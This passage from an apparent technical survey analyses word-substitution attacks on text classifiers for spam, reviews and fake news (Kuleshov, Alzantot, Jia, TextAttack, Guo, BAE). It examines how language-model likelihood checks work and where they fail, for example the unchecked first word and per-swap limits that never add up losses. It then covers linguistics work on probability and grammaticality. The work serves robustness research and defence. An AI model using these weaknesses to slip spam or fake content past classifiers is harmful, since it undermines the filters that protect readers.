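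The idea that spam is malformed also reflects the age of the emails, which come from the *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007), a collection of every message that reached one server between April and July of that year. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied more recent emails in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, and Columbia University summarises their estimate as at least 51% of spam being machine-written by April 2025. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors. In a well-written email, "pricey landowner" would stand out more, and a language model trained on such emails would have more regular text to learn from.

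Much other writing is still messy, including casual reviews and social media posts. On such text, an attacker who follows the approach of Kuleshov and colleagues has only the word vectors, and in the later version the part-of-speech rule, to keep the edits readable.

### What human raters thought of the texts

Kuleshov and colleagues checked whether people would still label the altered texts correctly. They took 100 random texts from each task and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to label both the original and the version altered to fool the LSTM. Five workers judged each text. Workers also rated the quality of the writing from 1 (lowest, probably written by a machine) to 5 (highest, probably written by a person).

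| | Spam | Yelp | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, original | 87% | 93% | 64% |
| Correct labels, adversarial | 93% | 87% | 58% |
| Writing quality, original | 2.64 | 2.37 | 2.72 |
| Writing quality, adversarial | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.47 |

The 2021 paper repeats these figures exactly, so they probably describe texts made with the 2018 settings.

The Yelp result is the most convincing. People labelled 87% of the altered reviews correctly, while the LSTM labelled only 24% correctly in the 2018 results. Human accuracy was six points lower than on the original reviews, which may mean that some edits changed the apparent opinion, but with only 100 reviews the gap could also be chance. The six-point rise for spam, which the authors do not explain, could also be chance. The fake-news result is weaker evidence because workers labelled only 64% of the original articles correctly, when guessing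 would give about 50%. If people can barely tell real news from fake, their labels are a poor test of whether an edit preserved the difference.

Kuleshov and colleagues take the similar quality scores to mean that the altered texts were about as well written as the originals, which also contained errors. But the originals scored only 2.4 to 2.7, below the midpoint of the scale, so the workers rated ordinary restaurant reviews closer to "probably written by a machine" than to "probably written by a person". Either the originals read badly or the workers could not judge them well, and in both cases a few odd words might make little difference to the score.

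The format of the texts may have contributed. The samples in the paper are in lower case, have spaces before the punctuation, split "don't" into "do n't", and replace rare words with "oov", for "out of vocabulary". If the workers saw the texts in this form, even a perfect review would have looked strange. The scale also combines two questions, how good the writing is and who wrote it, so a badly spelt review by a real customer has no obvious place on it.

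Other researchers have had trouble with similar ratings. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a person or a machine had written a passage. Over 70% of their "definitely" votes went to a person, although half the passages were machine-written, and the researchers brought in expert raters. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. Such workers might notice a grammatical error but miss a change of meaning.

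The spam scores are a good reason to doubt that the test was sensitive enough. The attack on spam had no bound on log-probability, and in one sample made for the LSTM, the sender declares "no volition to send you information". Yet the altered spam scored slightly higher than the original. If the test misses edits like this, its results cannot show that the bound kept the Yelp and news texts natural.

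In 2021 Kuleshov and colleagues added a more direct comparison, in which raters saw 500 originals from Yelp and 500 from the news dataset next to their altered versions. The raters scored how similar each pair was from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (identical).

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 53 | 40 | 121 | 180 | 106 |
| Fake news | 56 | 49 | 138 | 141 | 116 |

For Yelp, 57% of the pairs scored 4 or 5, compared with 51% for fake news. About a fifth of the pairs scored 1 or 2. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a real reader would never see the two versions together, so an edited text with a low score might still look fine on its own. This is true, but a low score may also mean that the edit changed the meaning, which is a problem even if the reader never sees the original.

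Some of the ratings are also hard to believe. The attack left about 90% of the words unchanged on average, yet raters called more than 10% of the pairs completely unrelated. Some raters may have been careless or used the lowest score for any text that no longer made sense.

Kuleshov and colleagues conclude that at least 20% of the altered texts are of very high quality "by any measure", based on the pairs that scored 5. A score of 5 means a rater saw no difference from the original. Raters gave the originals poor marks for writing, so an altered text could score 5 and still be poorly written.

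### Errors that passed the checks

The authors sorted the mistakes in their altered texts into three kinds. They do not say how common each kind was.

Syntactic errors break the grammar. In a headline about the Islamic State, "claim responsibility" became "petition responsibility", because "claim" as a noun can mean a kind of petition. "Never before has an fbi director" became "never until has an fbi director".

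Semantic errors change the meaning, as when "responsibility for shooting" became "responsibility for filming", which is a valid substitution only when "shooting" refers to a camera rather than a gun. In another version the phrase became "responsibility for ceasefire", an error that Kuleshov and colleagues attribute to the word vectors themselves.

Some of the attack's changes introduced factual errors. "Monday, March 16" became "Thursday, March 16", an assistant director of the FBI became an assistant director of the Pentagon, and Republicans' support for Trump became support for Obama. Kuleshov and colleagues consider such errors less of a problem in fake news and fake reviews, where the facts are wrong anyway. They suggest preventing the errors with software that recognises names and dates.

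These examples come from news text, where the 2-nat bound applied. "Thursday" is easy to explain, since weekdays are about equally likely before a date and a trigram model can't tell which one is correct. "Petition responsibility" is more surprising because the bound is meant to catch that kind of error. Kuleshov and colleagues don't give the log-probabilities, but the model may have relied on smoothing for both phrases, or a gain from another swap in the article may have offset the loss.

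Matching parts of speech would not necessarily prevent these errors either. "Claim" and "petition" can both be nouns or verbs, and "shooting" and "filming" have the same form. The rule also seems to have been loose. In a sample that appears only in the 2021 paper, "a great bartender" became "a fantastic waitresses" and "went recently" became "go earlier". Each replacement is the same part of speech as the original, but "waitresses" has the wrong number and "go" has the wrong tense.

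### Removing one constraint at a time

In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues tested what the bound on log-probability contributes by running the attack with only the semantic constraint, with only the bound, and with neither. They relied on people's judgements of the resulting texts. With neither constraint, the texts seemed poor. Adding either one improved them considerably, but each left its own pattern of errors.

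Kuleshov and colleagues show the same bar review altered by the full attack and by an unconstrained one. The unconstrained attack turned the review from 100% negative to 97% positive with three swaps, but the replacements were nonsense. "I used to come here" became "i traditions gs come here", and "it's not right for everyone" became "it's quibble right for everyone". The full attack made ten swaps and reached 93% positive. Most of its replacements, such as "pick" for "choose" and "frustrated" for "disappointed", are at least related to the original words. The constraints ruled out the most powerful swaps, so the search needed more of the weaker ones.

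This comparison removes both constraints at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the bound from that of the synonym list. For the versions with a single constraint, the authors give only their overall impression, without ratings or error counts. Neither paper therefore shows how much the bound improves a text when every replacement already comes from a list of near-synonyms.

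## Other ways to build the likelihood check

Kuleshov and colleagues limit the change in a whole text's log-probability to 2 nats. Other attacks use a different language model, give it only part of the text, score each swap separately, or replace the limit with a ranking or a penalty. These choices can matter more than the value of the threshold. For example, one publicly available version of the check also sets the threshold at 2 nats but can accept a text about 178 million times less probable than the original.

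### Ranking the candidates instead of setting a limit

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of edited texts and improves it over several generations. It makes each swap in four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. List up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance.
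3. Score each neighbour in the word's place with a language model, and keep the four with the highest scores.
4. Insert whichever of the four most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label.

The first generation contains 60 edited texts. To build each later generation, the program keeps the best text and creates 59 new ones. For each new text, it picks two parents, favouring those that score highest for the wrong label. It takes each word at random from one parent or the other, then makes another swap. The program stops when a text gets the wrong label or after 20 generations.

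The language model in step 3 compares the candidates only with each other, not with the word they would replace. The program therefore keeps four of the eight candidates even if all of them fit the sentence badly, and discards four even if all of them fit well. If a word has four or fewer neighbours within the distance limit, the filter removes nothing. Short lists are probably common, since about half the words in a 50,000-word vocabulary have no neighbours within the limit, according to figures in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

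The original paper describes this filter only as a ranking, and TextAttack implements it as a ranking that keeps the top few candidates. Jia and colleagues instead describe it as a limit on how far the log-likelihood may fall.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 film reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the classifiers had already labelled correctly. The sentence pairs came from a textual entailment task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average, and on 70% of the sentence pairs, changing 23%. The sentence pairs were harder because the attacker could edit only one sentence in each pair. The editable sentences average nine words, so the 25% cap on changed words usually allows only two swaps.

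Applying the same four steps greedily, without a population, fooled the review classifier only 52% of the time. That comparison shows the value of the genetic search. But both versions used the language model, and the paper reports no run without it, so the success rates don't show how much the filter contributed.

Twenty volunteers labeled the sentiment of altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the paper calls a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale. Neither task measured whether the altered reviews read naturally.

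### Which model scores the text and how much it reads

Alzantot and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the classifier's training data, so they use a general model that Google trained on a billion words, whereas Kuleshov and colleagues trained a trigram model on each task. The general model is so slow that TextAttack warns users about it and recommends a faster version of the attack. According to Jia and colleagues, this meant that Alzantot and colleagues could give the model only one word of context on either side of the swap.

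With a window that small, the check can miss an obvious error. Suppose an attacker changes "were" to "was" in "the actors in this film were good". The model is given only "film was good", which is fine on its own. The plural "actors" that makes "was" wrong is outside the window.

Jia and colleagues switched to a faster model and showed it six words on each side. If x₁ … xₙ are the words of the original text, they allow a replacement x̃ᵢ for word i if

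log P(xᵢ₋₆ … x̃ᵢ … xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆ … xᵢ … xᵢ₊₆) − 5

The model now scores a stretch of up to 13 words, enough to include "actors". The extra text helps only if the limit is strict enough to reject swaps the model scores as unlikely, and the limit of 5 nats is loose. It allows one swap to make the stretch up to 148 times less probable. In one of the paper's sample reviews, "the three leads were all good actors" became "the three leads was all good actors", and "tiring catch phrases" became "tiring captures phrases".

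TextAttack includes a version of this check with the same 5-nat limit and a window size of 6, but its text-handling code counts the window in total words rather than words on each side. Away from the ends of a text, the window covers three words before the swap and two after it, so it is less than half as long as in the paper.

Some attackers have kept the in-domain model. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, an anonymous conference submission, describes an attack that first rewrites whole sentences and then swaps individual words. It uses the two-sided bound from Kuleshov and colleagues, with a language model trained on the classifier's data and a limit of 2 nats for news and Yelp reviews. Like Kuleshov and colleagues, it switches the bound off for the same collection of spam and reports no spam results with the bound on. Its stated reason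 is that corrupted words make the language model ineffective.

### Scoring one word instead of the whole text

The TextAttack library lets users assemble an attack from separate components or run a "recipe", a ready-made version of a published attack (*TextAttack*, 2020). The recipe for the 2018 attack by Kuleshov and colleagues replaces their trigram model with GPT-2 and changes what the 2-nat limit applies to.

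Suppose the original text contains "it was a great idea" and the attacker tries replacing "great" with "large". TextAttack's GPT-2 code runs GPT-2 once on the original text before the swapped word, up to and including "it was a". GPT-2 returns a raw score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The code looks up the scores for "great" and "large", and TextAttack's general language-model constraint rejects the swap if the score for "large" is lower by 2 or more.

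Raw scores are not log-probabilities. If z(w) is the raw score of token w, its log-probability is

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σᵥ e^z(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum depends on the preceding text but not on which token one looks up. Both scores come from the same run on the same preceding text, so the sum cancels:

log p(large) − log p(great) = z(large) − z(great)

If GPT-2 gives "large" a raw score of 10.5 and "great" a raw score of 12.0, the log-probability of "large" is 1.5 nats lower, whatever the softmax sum is. Comparing raw scores would fail if the code ran GPT-2 separately on the text before the word in the original and in the edited version, because the two sums could then differ.

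The calculation is valid, but it ignores everything after the swapped word, so it measures much less than the full change in the text's log-probability. "It was a great room" and "it was a great idea" have the same words before "great", so the check gives the same result for "large" in both, although "a large idea" is odd English. The bound of Kuleshov and colleagues would also count the swap's effect on the probability of "room" or "idea".

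The code also uses only the first token of each word. GPT-2 splits many rarer words into several tokens, and the probability of the first token is always at least as high as that of the whole word. A rare replacement can therefore look more likely than it is. If GPT-2 splits the original word instead, the original looks too likely and the check becomes too strict. Two words that begin with the same token get the same score.

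Another problem is that GPT-2 normally stores a word and the space before it as a single token, but TextAttack leaves the space at the end of the preceding text and looks up the word without it. This arrangement is rare in ordinary GPT-2 input, so the scores may be less reliable than usual.

If no letters come before the swapped word, the code returns zero for both versions and the swap passes. An attacker can therefore replace the first word of a text with any candidate on the list, however badly it fits. The same is true of a word preceded only by digits or punctuation, such as the first word after "10/10" in a review that opens with the score.

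TextAttack's check differs most from the original bound when an attack makes several swaps, because it tests only the words changed in the latest step and never adds up the losses. If each swap lowers the log-probability of its own word by 1.9 nats and doesn't affect the other words, two swaps lose 3.8 nats in total, but TextAttack tests each 1.9-nat loss separately.

| Swaps | Total fall | Text becomes less probable by a factor of | Limit of 2 nats on the whole text | Limit of 2 nats on each swap |
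|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 nats | 6.7 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 3.8 nats | 45 | fails | passes |
| 10 | 19 nats | 178 million | fails | passes |

The limit on each swap is stricter than the original bound in that a gain from one swap can't offset a loss from another. It also doesn't tighten as texts get longer. But it provides no useful limit on the total loss in a heavily edited text.

Anyone using TextAttack's recipe to reproduce the 2018 attack should therefore expect different texts. The recipe also stops under a different condition. It counts an attack as successful once the score for the correct label falls below 0.7, whereas the 2018 paper requires the score for the wrong label to reach 0.7. With two classes, the recipe would count a classifier as fooled even if it still gave the correct label a score of 0.65.

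Other attacks also test each swap separately. Under the rule of Jia and colleagues, 20 swaps could each lose up to 5 nats, for a total of up to 100. The attack in *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* tests each candidate word alone and then combines up to five swaps per round, with no further likelihood test in the pseudo-code. Its two-sided formula looks the same as the original bound but no longer limits the finished text. The pseudo-code also omits the logarithms, presumably by mistake, since two probabilities can never differ by 2.

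### Testing only for a fall

The rules in TextAttack and in the paper by Jia and colleagues are one-sided. They reject a replacement that is much less likely than the original word but accept any that is more likely. Correcting "recieved" to "received" would pass, although the two-sided bound could reject it.

The original bound needs its upper limit because an attacker could otherwise raise the text's likelihood with some swaps and use the accumulated gain to offset one absurd word. Checks that test each swap separately don't need an upper limit for this purpose, since gains from one swap don't carry over to the next.

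The upper limit was also meant to keep a badly written message about as badly written as before. A one-sided rule doesn't do this, but that probably matters little to most attackers, since readers are less likely to notice a correction than a new mistake.

### Comparing with the original or the latest draft

Alzantot and colleagues look up neighbours and score candidates in the current draft, which may already contain several swaps. Jia and colleagues point out three problems with this. One swap can change whether another is allowed, so it is hard to define which edited texts the attacker can reach. The attack must also rerun the language model after each change. Finally, it can replace the same word repeatedly, and the meaning can shift a little further each time.

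They linked every word to its neighbours, then to the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. One linked group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A word could therefore drift to its opposite through a chain of small steps, even though counter-fitting is supposed to keep antonyms apart.

Jia and colleagues needed a fixed set of edits because they wanted to prove that a classifier could withstand all of them. The median film review in their data has 10³¹ possible edited versions, too many to test one by one. They calculated the range of values that the allowed replacements for each word can produce and followed these ranges through the classifier. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of allowed swaps can change it. This method requires a list of replacements for each word that doesn't depend on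 the other swaps.

They therefore make all the lists from the original text and allow each word to change only once. They train the classifier against every neighbour, so that it doesn't become specialised to one language model, and apply the likelihood check only when testing the finished classifier. Their best classifier for film reviews still labelled 75.0% correctly under the genetic attack, and for 74.2% they could prove that no permitted edit would change the label. A normally trained classifier of the same type labelled only 7.9% correctly under attack. Their training method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

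One weakness of making the lists from the original text is that the check doesn't score nearby swaps together. In one sample review, "bad cliched writing" became "wicked corny writing". The check would have scored "wicked cliched writing" and "bad corny writing", but not the final phrase.

Scoring candidates in the current draft only partly solves this. The genetic algorithm can take "wicked" from one parent and "corny" from the other, and the language model then scores only the next swap. Kuleshov and colleagues' bound avoids both weaknesses by scoring the whole draft, with all its swaps, against the original.

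TextAttack lets the user compare each new draft with either the original text or the previous draft. In the GPT-2 recipe, this choice affects only the text before the swapped word, because the recipe never changes a word twice and so always replaces an original word. By default, the comparison uses the original text, so GPT-2 scores each replacement as if none of the earlier swaps had happened. TextAttack's version of the check by Jia and colleagues instead scores the original word among its original neighbours and the replacement within the edited text, so earlier swaps nearby can affect the comparison.

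### A penalty instead of a limit

A limit gives a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can instead add improbability to the quantity that the search tries to minimise, so that awkward wording has a cost but is never forbidden. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, minimise the sum

attack loss + λ₁ × (−log P(x′)) + λ₂ × (difference in meaning between x and x′)

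The attack loss is zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a chosen margin. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for improbable wording and for changed meaning. The meaning penalty matches each token of the original with the most similar token of the edited text, using vectors that depend on context.

This approach needs a gradient, which words do not normally provide. Guo and colleagues obtain one by giving every token in the vocabulary an adjustable probability at every position in the text. They feed the classifier an average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities, with random noise that keeps the average close to a single token. Because the probabilities are continuous, the program can adjust them all at once by following the gradient through the classifier and the language model. This requires access to the classifier's internals, unlike the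 attacks by Kuleshov and colleagues and by Alzantot and colleagues. It also requires a language model that divides text into the same tokens as the classifier.

After 100 rounds of adjustment, the program draws up to 100 texts from the resulting probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. It applies no further test of fluency or meaning.

The penalty uses the log-probability of the edited text, not the change from the original. This does not affect a search that minimises a sum, because the original's log-probability is a constant and subtracting it from every candidate's score leaves the best candidate the same. The choice does matter for a limit on likelihood, because it determines where the limit falls.

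With a penalty, the search also keeps looking for more natural wording when a text is easy to misclassify, even if the wording would already meet a 2-nat limit. But if the classifier is hard to fool, the search may accept a very improbable word, because a penalty doesn't rule any word out.

How readily it does so depends on the weights, and here the paper and the code differ. In the paper's formula, a swap that makes the text 5 nats less probable adds 5 to the sum when λ₁ is 1, the value reported in the paper. Facebook's published code, *whitebox_attack.py*, averages the penalty over the tokens, so the same swap in a 100-token text adds only about 0.05. Ignoring the change in meaning, the swap is then worth making if it reduces the attack loss by more than 0.05. The averaged penalty for each word becomes weaker as the text gets longer.

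The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier on AG News, a collection of short news items, from 95.1% to 2.5%. It left most of the other classifiers with accuracy below 10%.

Guo and colleagues also compare results with and without the likelihood penalty, keeping every other setting the same. In the headline of one original article, Turkey is a step closer to Brussels, and in the text, the European Commission will approve accession talks with Turkey. With the penalty, the "European Commission" became the "eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona. Without it, Turkey was a step closer to "Uber", and the text included "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". In a second example, "personal computers" became "personal consumers" with the penalty, while the version without it contained "doublearound" and "1.3 billion audits investors".

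The penalty clearly helped in these examples, mostly by keeping the search from joining tokens into non-words, but it did not preserve the facts or the meaning. The comparison is also weak evidence about attacks that choose from a list of synonyms, because every item on such a list is already a real word, which leaves the language model much less to prevent.

*TextGrad* (2022) describes another gradient-based attack with a likelihood penalty, but it uses a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. The penalty is the increase in the model's prediction error when the attack replaces the original word. This is a soft version of a word-by-word comparison with the original, and unlike TextAttack's GPT-2 check, it accounts for the words that follow the replacement.

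### Using a masked model to propose words

A masked model can also supply the replacement words. The attacker hides a word and uses the model's most likely predictions for the gap as candidates. This combines finding possible words with ranking them by how well they fit, which Alzantot and colleagues did in separate steps. Guo and colleagues list several attacks from 2020 that get their candidates from masked models, including BAE and BERT-Attack, which both use BERT.

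TextAttack lists four modes for BAE: replacing a word, inserting one beside it, doing either, or doing both in turn. The original 2-nat bound works poorly for insertions, because even an ordinary adjective could use up all 2 nats. A masked model avoids this problem because it only ranks the words that could fill the new gap.

A masked model's suggestions tend to fit the sentence but may change or even reverse its meaning. In "the food was ___", for example, "good" and "bad" are both likely. Counter-fitted neighbours are meant to preserve the meaning, though they may not fit the sentence. An attack that uses a masked model therefore depends more heavily on its separate test of meaning, usually a minimum similarity between sentence vectors.

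The number of suggestions also acts as a kind of threshold. A longer list gives the attack more ways to fool the classifier but includes less likely words. The BERT-Attack paper uses 48 candidates, while TextAttack uses 8 by default to save time. As in the ranking by Alzantot and colleagues, the lowest-ranked word on the list may be quite likely in one sentence and very unlikely in another.

Guo and colleagues object that masked models deal poorly with words made of several tokens. BERT-Attack proposes candidates for each token and then scores the combinations, so a three-token word with 48 candidates per token would have 110,592 combinations. They also note that such attacks must change tokens one at a time in an arbitrary order. Their own attack adjusts the whole text at once, but it cannot insert or delete tokens.

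In their tests on film reviews, BAE reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 93.0% to 24.0%, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4%. TextFooler, which takes replacements from word vectors, reduced it to 13.6%. BAE's texts were closest in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure, so BAE may have succeeded less partly because it made milder changes. The attacks also differ in several other ways, so these results don't show which source of replacements is better.

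The table compares the main designs. "Per swap" means that the check never adds up the changes from different swaps.

| Attack or code | Scoring model | Text the model reads | Test or penalty | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and colleagues | Trigram model trained on the classifier's data | Whole text | Total change below 2 nats, up or down | Original text |
| *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* | Model trained on the classifier's data | Whole text | Change of at most 2 nats per swap, up or down | Draft with rewritten sentences |
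| Alzantot and colleagues | General model trained on a billion words | One word on each side | Among the best four of up to eight candidates | Other candidates in the current draft |
| Jia and colleagues | Faster general model | Six words on each side | Fall of at most 5 nats per swap | Original text |
| TextAttack's GPT-2 check | GPT-2 | Everything before the word | Fall of less than 2 nats per swap | Original text by default |
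| Guo and colleagues | Model with the same tokens as the classifier | Whole text | Penalty for low probability, no limit | Nothing |
| *TextGrad* | Masked model | Both sides of the word | Penalty for an increase in prediction error | Original word |
| BAE and BERT-Attack | BERT | Both sides of the word | Among the model's most likely suggestions | Other suggestions |

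## What a change in log-probability says about grammar

The bound treats a large change in log-probability as a sign that an edit has damaged the writing. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the classic reason to doubt that probability can measure grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, and hardly anyone could have said it before he did. English speakers still recognise it as a sentence, but "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" strikes them as a jumble. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) quotes his prediction that if strings of equal length were ranked by how closely they resemble English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

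Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, add a counting argument against any fixed probability cut-off. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Any cut-off above zero therefore admits a finite number of sentences, but a language allows infinitely many. They also compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak", which people find about equally acceptable, although the second is much less probable because "yak" is a rare word.

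The bound largely avoids this problem because it compares an edited text with its original. A language model can give "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a very low probability and still give "colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" a much lower one.

Attackers also want their text to seem natural to readers, which is slightly different from being grammatical. Linguists call this naturalness "acceptability", and *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) lists syntax, meaning, context of use and sentence length among the influences on it. A grammatical spam email would still make its recipient suspicious if it were nonsense. A low probability can therefore be a useful warning even when the grammar is fine, as with "a large idea". But probability also depends on things readers don't mind, such as how common a word is.

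### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues separate these influences with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer first has a message m, and then puts it into words either correctly (g = 1) or with a grammatical error (g = 0). The probability of a string of words s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the sum runs over every possible message and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message at all. P(g | m) is the probability of doing so correctly or incorrectly, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly s.

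To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that each message has only one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, although they describe the same event. Under this assumption, an adversarial edit changes the message even if it only swaps one word for a perfect synonym.

Errors are rare in the model. A writer makes one with a small probability ε, and there are K different errors to make, so each particular error multiplies the probability of a string by roughly ε/K. If no much more common message lies a few errors away, the sum reduces to

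log P(s) ≈ log P(m) + d × log(ε/K)

where m is now the most likely message behind s, and d is the number of errors in it. A correct sentence has d = 0, so its log-probability is about that of its message. Since ε/K is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and each error lowers the total.

They illustrate this with eight strings, made by combining "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives these three higher probabilities on average than the other five. But it also tends to give higher probabilities to strings that mention a single moon, presumably because people seldom write about more than one. It therefore gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge".

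A language model can assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", even though the first is ungrammatical, because sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the model has failed to learn the grammar, since the two sentences also differ in how likely their messages are.

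### Testing the framework on 280,000 pairs

The framework leads to three predictions. Two concern minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that express the same message and differ by a single error, and the third concerns unpaired sentences. Hu and colleagues tested all three on existing collections of about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They scored the English sentences with GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3-70B, and the Chinese sentences with two models trained on Chinese text.

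They first predict that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. The correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning, which they measured by the distance between sentence vectors. They found a strong positive correlation in both languages, and it generally weakened as predicted. But this is fairly weak evidence for the framework. The sentences in a pair share most of their words and are about equally long, so their log-probabilities would correlate under almost any theory.

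The second prediction, which is closer to an attacker's concern, is that within a pair, the fall in log-probability should track how much worse people find the ungrammatical sentence. Hu and colleagues used examples from a linguistics journal and a Chinese syntax textbook, with each sentence rated on its own on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, because some journal examples paired sentences about different things, such as bruised apples and a submarine. Falls in log-probability correlated with falls in acceptability. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs with less similar meanings, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern of that kind.

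Their last prediction, which is Chomsky's, is that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when all the sentences are mixed together, because differences between messages affect probability much more than errors do. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. They tried the plain log-probability and four adjusted scores on the English sentences, and none had an AUC above 0.75 with either model. When they instead compared each sentence with its partner, the grammatical one scored higher about 80% of the time.

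Pairing helps, but the models still put about one pair in five in the wrong order, even though researchers built most of the pairs to isolate a single error. Catching errors with the bound is harder still, because Hu and colleagues count a pair as correct if the grammatical sentence is more probable by any margin, whereas the bound rejects an error only if it lowers the log-probability by at least 2 nats. If an error lowered it by 1 nat, the model would be scored as correct in their test, but the error would pass an attacker's check.

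### What follows for a swapped word

Hu and colleagues did not study adversarial edits, so the following is an inference from their framework. Suppose the original text x has the message m and contains d errors, and the edited text x′ has the message m′ and d′ errors. Subtracting one log-probability from the other gives

log P(x′) − log P(x) ≈ [log P(m′) − log P(m)] + (d′ − d) × log(ε/K)

Errors already in the original cancel, which supports Kuleshov and colleagues' decision to compare an altered message with its own original, even when the original is sloppy. If the two messages are equally likely, the first bracket is zero and the change reflects only the new errors. Otherwise, the bound limits the sum of the first bracket and the effect of the new errors, and only the second concerns grammar.

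The table shows four swaps with invented numbers. In this example, "delectable" is a twentieth as common as "delicious", "asked" is 100 times as common as "inquired", and leaving the ending off "asked" lowers the log-probability by 6 nats, as it would if writers made that mistake about one time in 400.

| Swap | Change from the message | Change from the error | Total | Result at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
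| "The waiter asked about allergies", "asked" → "ask" | 0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | fails |
| "The soup was delicious", "delicious" → "delectable" | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | fails |
| "The waiter inquired about allergies", "inquired" → "asked" | +4.6 | 0 | +4.6 | fails |
| "The waiter inquired about allergies", "inquired" → "ask" | +4.6 | −6.0 | −1.4 | passes |

The bound gets the first swap right because the message stays the same and only the grammar changes. It then rejects "delectable", a correct synonym, for being rare. The two-sided rule does worse on the last two rows. It rejects the correct "asked" as a replacement for "inquired" because the log-probability rises too much, but it accepts the ungrammatical "ask" because the gain from using a more common word offsets most of the drop from the grammatical error. A one-sided rule would accept both replacements.

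Writers tend to choose common words, so most swaps probably replace a common word with a rarer one. The bound would then usually err by rejecting good synonyms, which leaves the attacker fewer options but doesn't harm the text. It should be less likely to let a grammatical error through on any one swap. But an attack tries thousands of swaps and can keep only those that pass, so the few errors that introduce a more common word have many chances to reach the finished text. Word vectors readily supply such candidates, as when Kuleshov and colleagues' attack replaced "went" with "go".

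The subject of a text also affects the first bracket. Both restaurant queries were grammatical, so the 1.8 nats that "chinese" gained over "english" came entirely from the message. With an in-domain language model, swapping in a word about a topic that is common in the dataset also raises the probability, and this can offset the drop from a grammatical error elsewhere in the text.

### Correcting for word frequency

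One response is to remove the effect of word frequency before comparing the texts. Lau and colleagues tested several ways of turning a sentence's probability into an acceptability score. Let n be the number of words in the sentence and U(s) the product of the words' overall frequencies, which is the probability a model would give the sentence if it ignored context completely. Their most successful general-purpose score is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had introduced in 2012 for another task:

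SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log U(s)) / n

A word raises a sentence's SLOR if it is more likely in its context than in the language at large. "Yak" lowers both log P and log U, so "I saw a yak" no longer scores lower than "I saw a cat" merely because "yak" is rare. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated.

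To test the scores, Lau and colleagues took sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing and speech, and used software to translate them into another language and back. This produced 2,500 sentences with errors of varying severity, which crowd workers rated for acceptability. The table shows how closely four scores correlated with the average ratings. The trigram model is the same kind that Kuleshov and colleagues used, but it was trained on about 100 million words, much more text than their fake-news dataset contains. The neural model is an early recurrent network.

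| Score | Formula | Trigram model | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log P(s) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Divided by length | log P(s) / n | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Frequency subtracted | log P(s) − log U(s) | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| SLOR | (log P(s) − log U(s)) / n | 0.41 | 0.53 |

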